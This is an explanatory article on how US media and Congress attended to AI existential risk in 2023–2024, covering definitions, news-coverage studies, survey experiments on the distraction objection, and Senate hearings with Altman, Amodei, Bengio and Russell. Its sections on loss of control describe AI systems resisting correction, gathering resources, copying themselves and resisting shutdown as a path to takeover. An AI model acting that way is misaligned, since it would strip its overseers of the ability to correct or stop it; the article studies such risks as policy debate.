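# Political attention to AI existential risk in the United States, 2023 to 2024, and the forecasts of whether it would reach mainstream politics

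## What AI existential risk means and how political attention is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Researchers had debated it for decades before 2023, when it became a topic in American newspapers, Senate hearings and White House documents. It was almost absent from the 2024 presidential campaign. How much political attention rose, and whether it then fell much, depends on which disasters count as existential and what counts as political attention.

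### Existential, extinction and catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the term "existential risk" to any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but his definition also covers a permanent tyranny under which everybody survives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all meaningful influence over events and any means of regaining it. The paper uses "AI extinction risk" only for the biological end of the species.

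Congress defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom. Since the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, the U.S. Code has defined it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which leaves out the permanent tyranny that Bostrom includes. The Act also ordered a federal assessment of such risks, and the Department of Homeland Security asked the research organisation RAND to do the analysis. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compared the statute's definition with Bostrom's and decided to interpret the statute broadly, considering well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths. They also found that researchers define "extinction" differently, with some using the word once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

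Other writers prefer a narrower definition. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain that campaigners and critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose that "existential" should primarily mean extinction, since the public argument is mostly about everyone dying. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's former research centre at Oxford, sometimes preferred "extinction risk" because everyone understands it, while "existential risk" is jargon.

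US bills usually use the term "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, that need not end humanity. There is no agreed threshold for it. The U.S. Code describes global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but its separate definition of a "catastrophic incident" is broad enough to include a severe hurricane. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at harm affecting about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists six catastrophic AI risks, including weapons, loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk.

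These differences change any count of what politicians say. Suppose a senator speaks three sentences in a hearing:

- "AI could kill every human being." (extinction risk)
- "AI could take control away from people for good." (existential risk, without extinction)
- "AI could help a terrorist cell kill a million people with an engineered virus." (catastrophic risk)

From the same hearing, a researcher would record one warning by counting only those about extinction, two by using Bostrom's definition, and three by counting everything catastrophic or worse. A computer search for the word "existential" would miss all three, but it would pick up Lloyd Austin, as Secretary of Defense, calling climate change an existential threat. Willis and colleagues mention his remark in a footnote.

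### Loss of control, misuse and the main objection

Most discussion in Washington concerns two routes to disaster, loss of human control and misuse. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists both, along with cyberattacks, among the harms behind the growing concern. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual argument about loss of control. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine. Whatever goal a system ends up with, staying switched on and gathering resources will help it reach that goal, so it has a reason to resist correction. If such a system could also improve itself until it became a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, people probably could not regain control. In the misuse route, AI gives a malicious person the expertise to build a biological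 or chemical weapon. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. By 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies were releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence of danger than showing that the models provide it. Misuse has a political advantage because legislators can take it seriously without believing anything about superintelligence. But it is more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction, so a strict count of attention to existential risk tends to exclude it.

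Sceptics mainly reply that the risk is speculative and that discussing it draws attention away from the harm AI already does through misinformation, biased algorithms and the loss of privacy. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has pointed out that some of the people issuing the warnings have invested heavily in AI companies. The sceptics have a fair case on the evidence. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence on either the likelihood or the consequences of AI risk, and called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe deeply uncertain. A RAND scientist went further in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, arguing that killing every human would be harder than people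 suppose.

The charge of distraction is separate because it is a claim about political attention. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the hype and investment around AI. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and faster development then caused the worry. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so they are not neutral. If talk of extinction crowded out other AI subjects in the press or in Congress, counts of what journalists and members of Congress wrote and said should show it.

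### From ChatGPT to the Statement on AI Risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try, in November 2022. The 2024 AI Index Report, cited by Swoboda and colleagues, found that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and the first public demand to halt AI development came within days.

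The Future of Life Institute made that demand in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Its legislative programme consisted of new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to help people tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter had over 1,100 signatures, including Elon Musk's, when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, and the total later passed 31,000. Fortune described the institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, as one of the most vocal groups calling for regulation.

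The letter's wording is a good test of any method of counting attention to existential risk. The letter asks whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". By Bostrom's definition that is existential risk, or close to it. The letter gives equal prominence to propaganda and the automation of jobs. A keyword search would miss it because its body never uses the words "extinction" or "existential", though "existential" appears in the titles of works it cites.

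In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI and who later won a Nobel Prize, announced that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely. Swoboda and colleagues report that worry about the potentially devastating effects of AI led to his decision. After that, it was harder for journalists to present such warnings as coming only from philosophers and activists, because one of the field's most cited scientists had given up a post at a leading company to make them.

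The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, with Hinton as the first signatory. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of three leading AI companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Yoshua Bengio, who with Hinton was one of the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and people from well outside the field, such as Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. One sitting member of Congress, Representative Ted Lieu, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisation confirmed each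 signature by email or personal contact.

The Statement's brevity helped its organisers, because a sentence with no policy in it gave signers little to disagree about. The preamble presents the Statement as a way to show how many experts shared the worry. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the same day, expressed hope that it would move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public treats as respectable. The brevity also left room for suspicion about why the heads of AI companies would advertise the deadliness of their own product, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked whether the Statement was a marketing ploy. Attention is hard to measure consistently across the two documents, because the Statement mentioned extinction without asking for any particular action, while the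 pause letter asked for a great deal of government action and never used the word "extinction".

### Mentions, belief, salience and action

People who say that AI risk "went mainstream" in 2023, or that it failed to, may have any of four things in mind.

Mentions are the easiest to measure. A researcher picks a body of text (a newspaper's archive, hearing transcripts, the record of a debate) and counts the passages that match a list of terms. The result depends heavily on the list, as the pause letter shows. It also depends on the total volume of text, because a newspaper that prints three times as many articles about AI will probably print more about extinction too. Researchers also have to read the passages to distinguish a senator who mocks the idea from one who endorses it.

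Polls measure belief by asking people whether they agree with a claim. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited one in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Agreeing requires little of respondents, who can sincerely hold this belief without thinking about it between surveys, and can vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

Salience is how much an issue weighs with voters against other issues. The standard measure is the most important problem question, in which the polling firm Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. Respondents must think of AI unprompted, ahead of issues such as inflation and immigration. This is a demanding test, and it can miss an issue that many people would rank fifth or that a small group cares about intensely. It still comes much closer than a belief poll to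 measuring what a campaign manager wants to know. The press release blurred belief and salience by claiming that the Statement had established extinction risk as "one of the world's most important problems". The Statement gave the signers' own ranking of the risk, which is not evidence of how voters rank it.

Action means what governments do through bills, statutes, executive orders and budgets. These carry different weight, since any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most bills die in committee. Action can also come well before the other three. Congress wrote "existential risk" into federal law on 23 December 2022, in the annual defence authorisation act. That was about three weeks after ChatGPT appeared and three months before the pause letter, too early for a wave of public concern about chatbots to explain the law. The statute's list of threats includes "emerging technologies"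 but does not name AI; RAND's analysts took AI to be one of those technologies.

### How a forecasting question works

Forecasters have tried to predict several of these things, and each forecasting question must specify which one it covers. The question's writer sets resolution criteria, the rules that decide how it will be settled. For an invented question such as "Will a major-party nominee mention AI existential risk in a televised presidential debate before 5 November 2024?", the criteria must specify whether a warning about AI-made bioweapons is enough, whether a reply to a moderator counts, and which transcript will be used. On Metaculus, a website where nobody stakes money, each participant gives a probability, and the site combines these into a community prediction that gives recent forecasts more weight. Manifold is a play-money market where users buy and sell shares in Yes or No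 with a site currency, and readers treat the price as a probability. Kalshi is an exchange that uses dollars. A Yes contract there pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of seven cents implies a chance of about 7 percent, though fees, thin trading and a long wait for the payout can push the price away from what traders believe.

On any platform, the forecast probability applies only to the question's resolution criteria. If the criteria require the word "extinction", a nominee could spend five minutes on machines escaping human control without using it, and the question would still resolve No. A single result is also weak evidence of the forecasters' accuracy. Events they give a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten, and checking this takes many resolved questions.

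## How the press covered AI existential risk

Before ChatGPT, American newspapers covered AI mainly as a business and technology story. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) reviews earlier research, including a study that found this pattern in five large US newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Journalists in that decade wrote about the benefits of AI more often than the risks, but were more specific about the risks. By the end of May 2023, one of the five papers, the Los Angeles Times, was covering the Statement on AI Risk.

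### The rise in spring 2023

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* that news coverage of AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's launch, from a level that was already high by historical standards. They used Google to search 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning". Eight of the sites were American, including CNN, Fox News and USA Today. The search covered 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months either side of the launch. After removing duplicates and pages that mentioned AI only outside the article itself, they had 5,846 articles about AI.

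The study also used software to label each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic. After the launch, journalists linked AI more closely with danger and gave experts and political leaders more space. But danger is a much broader idea than extinction, and the study has other limits. Google may favour recent pages, which would exaggerate the rise. The New York Times and the Washington Post are missing because of their paywalls. The data end one day after the Statement appeared, so they cover the rise but nothing that followed.

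The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the Statement all came during this climb. So did a Time essay, published a week after the letter, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone. He called for AI development to stop altogether. Google searches for existential risk from AI jumped that spring and fell back towards their old level by the end of the year, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" kept growing. Search data reflects readers' curiosity and is only a rough guide to press coverage.

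*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, comes closer to a direct measure. Coders read articles and marked each as being about short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. The number of articles grew quickly from January 2023. Articles on short-term risk, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, increased most, while those on long-term risk increased only modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk. Sweden is a poor stand-in for the United States, but the study separates the two kinds of risk over time, which Ryazanov and colleagues did not attempt.

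### How search terms change the trend

The choice of search terms can even reverse the trend, as these invented figures for one newspaper show:

| Articles containing | June 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| any mention of AI | 200 | 600 |
| "extinction" | 20 | 6 |
| "existential" | 24 | 24 |
| "AI safety" | 10 | 60 |

The measured trend in coverage depends on the search term. A search for "extinction" would show a steep fall. In June 2023 nearly every story about the Statement would contain the word, because the Statement does, but a year later a reporter describing the same worry might write "catastrophic risk" or "loss of control". The count for "existential" stays at 24 articles, though some of those would be about AI as an existential threat to screenwriters or local newspapers. As a share of all AI articles, it falls from 12 percent to 4 percent. The count for "AI safety" grows sixfold.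 Officials had taken up the phrase by then (Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023), and people also use it for chatbots that give teenagers bad advice.

The article count covering the longest period uses very broad search terms. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words for risk and uncertainty, such as "danger", "fear" and "crisis". Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, especially sharply after 2022, so by this measure coverage of AI risk did not fade after 2023.

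This does not show that extinction returned to the news, because coverage of existential risk could have doubled or halved between 2023 and 2025 without noticeably changing Shen's total. An article on technology shares that mentions investors' fears could pass the filter. Shen used a computer to sort the articles into 18 recurring topics and read the 20 most typical articles in each. Shen dropped four topics in which three or fewer of the 20 articles discussed a harm from AI, and matched the rest to the seven risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from dozens of earlier lists. The category for AI system safety, which includes machines that pursue their own goals, received a weight of zero, even though the sample contains a story headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". The method picks up only themes that recur often enough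 to form a topic, and stories like that one were presumably too few or too scattered.

### Existential risk as a share of AI news

The best evidence on what share of the news about AI's harms concerned humanity's survival comes from two studies by the same team. Both use data from January 2022 to October 2024 from GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, began with about 1.2 million web addresses that matched a list of some 40 AI terms, from "chatbot" to "predictive policing". They kept those from national news outlets they had a political bias rating for, and downloaded 42,853 articles from 27 countries, a little over a quarter of those they tried. OpenAI's model GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described effects of AI and wrote a one-sentence summary of each harm, 47,731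 in all from 16,312 articles. Two of the three researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand, creating new categories where existing ones did not fit, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

Existential risk, defined here as threats to humanity, loss of control and AI acting against human interests, appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles that reported harms and in fewer than 3 percent of all 42,853 articles. Among North American articles that reported harms, existential risk appeared in 6.7 percent, societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation in 50.9 percent, and legal and rights-related risks, including privacy, bias and copyright, in 32.9 percent.

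Even that figure is probably a little high. The two human coders marked 38 of their 1,060 harms as existential. GPT-4o correctly labeled about 36 of those but wrongly added about a dozen others. In the published instructions to the model, the entry for existential threats has a definition about unequal access to AI, apparently copied from the entry above it. If GPT-4o received that text, it must have classified harms by the label rather than the definition, because otherwise its results could hardly have matched the human coders' so closely.

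*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied similar methods to six countries but took its categories from the MIT repository. The US part covers 7,983 articles from 69 sites. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.1 percent of them, three times the North American share for existential risk in the 27-country study, which covered the same period and used the same database. The share is higher because the category is wider, including chatbots that fail at moral reasoning as well as machines that seek power. The category also leaves out some catastrophic risks, such as a terrorist building a weapon with AI's help, which belongs under "malicious actors and misuse". The 20.1 percent is therefore not the share of news about AI catastrophe.

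The six-country study shows which AI harms American journalists preferred to write about. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, mainly jobs, inequality, weak regulation and the race between companies or countries, appeared in 37.4 percent of US articles. Competition with China would fall under this category, but Allaham and colleagues give no separate figure for it. Malicious use, which includes propaganda, deepfakes and fraud, appeared in 31.1 percent. They pooled all 34 months in both studies, so the results cannot show whether elections and copyright replaced extinction after mid-2023 or had outweighed it all along. I think the second possibility probably overstates the case for the spring of 2023, because a 34-month average could easily hide a few weeks of heavy coverage.

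The samples are also unbalanced. In the six-country study, the team could download only 17.5 percent of the articles it had selected, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider supplied about a quarter of the American articles, so the results lean towards what business reporters cover. The samples also leave out television and talk radio.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

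Allaham and colleagues took political ratings for the American outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7 percent of articles at sites rated right, compared with 36.7 percent at sites rated left. Articles at sites rated right more often covered malicious use (43.1 percent against 36.2) and discrimination and toxic content (36.1 percent against 24.9). In the last category, right-leaning writers complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives, while left-leaning writers described mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour.

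Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differed more in subject than in tone when they covered AI system safety. Left-leaning outlets concentrated on unreliable products, such as chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind or escaping human control. The team noticed none of the politicised language that marked the coverage of bias. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent of articles) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent).

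These differences rest on little data. Sites rated right supplied 5.8 percent of the US sample, or roughly 460 articles, and 430 of those came from Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post. Fox Business counts as right-centre, along with Forbes and Fortune. The gap between 9.1 and 6.8 percent comes from worldwide data, and some of the regional figures behind it are fragile. In Oceania, existential risk reached 23.1 percent at right-leaning outlets, which is what three articles out of 13 would give. The counts also do not separate endorsement from mockery. The evidence casts doubt on the idea that only liberal outlets carried the warnings, but it is too thin to show that conservative readers saw more of them.

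### The objection that extinction talk is a distraction

Critics responded to the spring warnings within weeks. In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The Washington Post then ran a piece on students at elite universities who had become fixated on the subject, and called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk." Reporters also began to examine the funding behind the warnings, including donors' funding of policy staff in Washington.

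The complaint that talk of existential risk distracted from other AI problems was older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had made a version of it in Nature in 2016, and academics interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence, however important, drew the public away from more pressing problems. In 2023 governments began listening to warnings about existential risk. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, said that a "ghost story" was being used to hijack attention from what regulators needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, warned that talk of hypothetical harm "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

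Attention is limited, so a politician or editor who takes up extinction must neglect something else, but that could be either another AI harm, such as biased hiring software, or a subject unrelated to AI. Alarm about extinction might even lead people to take other AI harms more seriously, since someone who has come to distrust a technology may distrust it generally.

The other claim is that the warnings serve AI companies, either as marketing or because legislators focused on future systems may not regulate current ones. Some people in the industry saw their interests differently. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time, and Nick Clegg of Meta warned in November 2023 against letting speculative worries crowd out immediate ones. If executives at some companies promoted the warnings while others dismissed them, corporate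 interest alone cannot explain the warnings, though it could still explain why particular executives signed them.

Existential risk appeared in about 7 percent of articles on AI's harms and societal risk in half of them, so extinction did not push other subjects out of the news over the period as a whole. The critics' fear for funding also looks exaggerated, at least in the short run. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million in August 2023, more than in any earlier grant to her, and ten foundations promised over $200 million that November for work on AI's present effects. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so a slower shift in funding would not have shown up by then.

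### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such coverage affects readers. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the website Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the comparison.

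Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the critics are right, reading about extinction should lower the ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the scale. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for testing many outcomes. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

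| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
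| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. Six of the seven results for immediate harms are positive, though most are weak evidence. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, which is what the critics would predict and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the larger third study, but I would not dismiss it entirely, because the studies were not exact repeats. People in the second study rated one statement from each category, while people in the third rated them all.

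Regardless of what they had read, participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Perhaps they did not picture extinction literally, or perhaps a ten-point scale could not capture how much worse it would be.

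The result is too narrow to prove the distraction claim false, although the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as proof. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants who rate each harm separately can raise one score without lowering another, but a Senate committee with limited time for hearings has to choose between topics. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the earlier studies to rank risks, sign a petition and judge AI policies, but their analysis of distraction rests on the three ratings. They also measured opinions after a single set of headlines, whereas the critics were worried about months of coverage and its effect on regulators and funders. The experiments provide no evidence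 on whether the companies benefited.

Higher ratings also don't mean that anybody will act on them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of them work in campaigning and communications, so they have a professional interest in how the message is framed. Their complaint is nearly the reverse of the one Nature made in 2023, because they think extinction talk holds the public's attention too weakly to compete with anything else.

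## What Congress said and did

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Statement on AI Risk, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee opened a series of hearings on rules for AI. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, began by playing a recording of software imitating his voice to read a speech written by ChatGPT. He listed harms including disinformation, housing discrimination and voice cloning, and said that the loss of huge numbers of jobs was perhaps the biggest nightmare. He raised the survival of humanity only when he started questioning the witnesses.

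### Sam Altman and the question about jobs

According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

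Altman answered the question about jobs, although the line is plainly not about unemployment. He said that GPT-4 was a tool, not a creature, that it did tasks rather than whole jobs, and that future jobs would be better. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of current AI, then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Blumenthal let Altman reply. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go quite wrong. He did not mention extinction in that answer, although he signed a statement about it two weeks later. A count of mentions would include one clear reference to existential risk from this exchange, made by a senator who thought it was about jobs.

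Altman suggested that the government license and test AI models above a certain level of capability. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the idea and compared it to the licensing of nuclear power plants. He wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licenses, and both Altman and Marcus agreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest, and thought existing regulators could handle many of the problems. Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could think that perhaps the most transformative technology ever did not need an agency.

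The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as supporting a federal AI agency at the hearing. But a senator could want an agency without believing AI might kill everyone. Graham mostly talked about social media companies, which a federal law, Section 230, shields from lawsuits over what their users post. He described a mother who complains to a company three times about the bullying of her child and cannot sue after the child's suicide. Durbin was also thinking of social media when he said he did not want to repeat the mistake of leaving a new industry alone.

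Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. His questions were about companies using it to predict and manipulate voters. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put election integrity and company liability in its headline. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had got ChatGPT to write a tweet sending voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked who would pay musicians such as Garth Brooks when AI used their work.

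### Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July 2023

Blumenthal spoke much more directly about extinction on 25 July. According to the transcript, in a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said people at home kept using the word "scary", and the image of a machine out of control, copying itself and perhaps creating a pandemic virus, held their attention. He said the witnesses had objectively described the dangers, "potentially even human extinction". He wanted a regulator that would also fund research into countermeasures, for example against an AI system that resisted being switched off. In the same statement, he said the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

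None of the three witnesses used the word "extinction" in his opening statement, though all three described threats that fall under existential risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic grouped the risks by how soon they might arise. In the long term, models might threaten humanity once they became truly autonomous. He focused on a medium-term risk, biological weapons, because it was severe and close.

Amodei based this warning on six months of work by Anthropic with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. The team found that AI tools could already supply some of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk AI would fill in all the missing steps within two or three years, and he told Hawley to think of 2025 or 2026. By 2025, several companies had added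 safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out the danger. This partly supports his warning, but he had made the stronger claim that the risk would be substantial.

He asked Congress to keep advanced chips and models away from hostile states and criminals, to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and to fund the science of testing. He said regulation would be a rubber stamp without reliable measurement. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency did the work.

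Yoshua Bengio was more concerned about loss of control. He thought human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away, and he wanted licences, independent audits and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. He also wanted several secure laboratories in allied countries to work on defences against a "rogue AI". He wanted more than one country involved so that if a democratic government stopped being democratic, it would not be the only one with power over a superhuman system. He said regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but he offered the figure without giving a starting probability or explaining how he reached it.

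Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the senators that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Russell studied how people could forever keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. He called the central difficulty the King Midas problem: a machine pursues the goal it is given, which may not be the one people meant. Language models add to the difficulty because nobody knows what goals they have picked up from imitating humans.

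Russell's proposals included two that dealt directly with loss of control, a kill switch for systems that broke into other computers or copied themselves and a rule forcing companies to withdraw products that crossed certain lines. He estimated that start-ups working on human-level AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no agency could match that spending. But a company at risk of losing a product would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding how the product worked.

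Blumenthal went further than his experts when he said they all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. He also imagined it deciding on its own to poison Washington's water supply. Bengio replied that it could also take a couple of decades. Amodei said the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two or three years off, though perhaps not by much. Blumenthal did not support the pause that the Future of Life Institute had demanded in March. He compared the industry to a gold rush and said he did not think a pause would happen.

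Hawley was present for the whole discussion but hardly addressed existential risk. He named his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. His "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and were in effect governments. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and about how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the chip supply. He also raised a Wall Street Journal report on Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT and earned, on average, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and telephone scams, and Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians. Even Blumenthal's first question to the panel was about the 2024 election.

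The advocacy group Center for AI Policy praised the members and witnesses for discussing existential risk in substance. Its *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) is a selection of quotations about "global security risks", and notes that the hearing also covered privacy, misinformation and jobs. It quotes Hawley twice, once on the power of AI companies over American families and once asking whether the Senate will act. Neither quotation mentions a threat to human survival, but a reader could easily think that Hawley had warned of one.

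### Romney and Hassan on catastrophic risk

A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, discussed catastrophic AI risks on 19 September 2023. Hassan said that Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's risks to public safety but less to catastrophic ones, such as terrorists using AI to develop unconventional weapons. The senior Republican, Mitt Romney of Utah, put himself among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). He saw enormous risks to humanity, national security and jobs. After the opening testimony, he said that it had only confirmed the fright in his soul.

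Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked on technology at the White House, made the most detailed requests. He warned of a point at which one person could cause a pandemic that killed millions. He explained that a person who knows how to make a nuclear bomb still has to obtain the fissile material, but human cells are themselves the factories for a pandemic, so he thought protecting the technical knowledge was critical.

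Alstott had six proposals:

- owners of very large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, would report them to the government, secure them and check who was using them for very large computations;
- developers of powerful models would have to protect them from theft during and after training;
- independent assessors would examine the largest models before training, during it and before release, and the government could hold back any that were not safe enough;
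- companies and government would have a protected way of telling each other about safety problems;
- sellers of gene synthesis equipment and services would have to know their customers;
- they would also have to screen longer orders of genetic material for signs of a dangerous germ.

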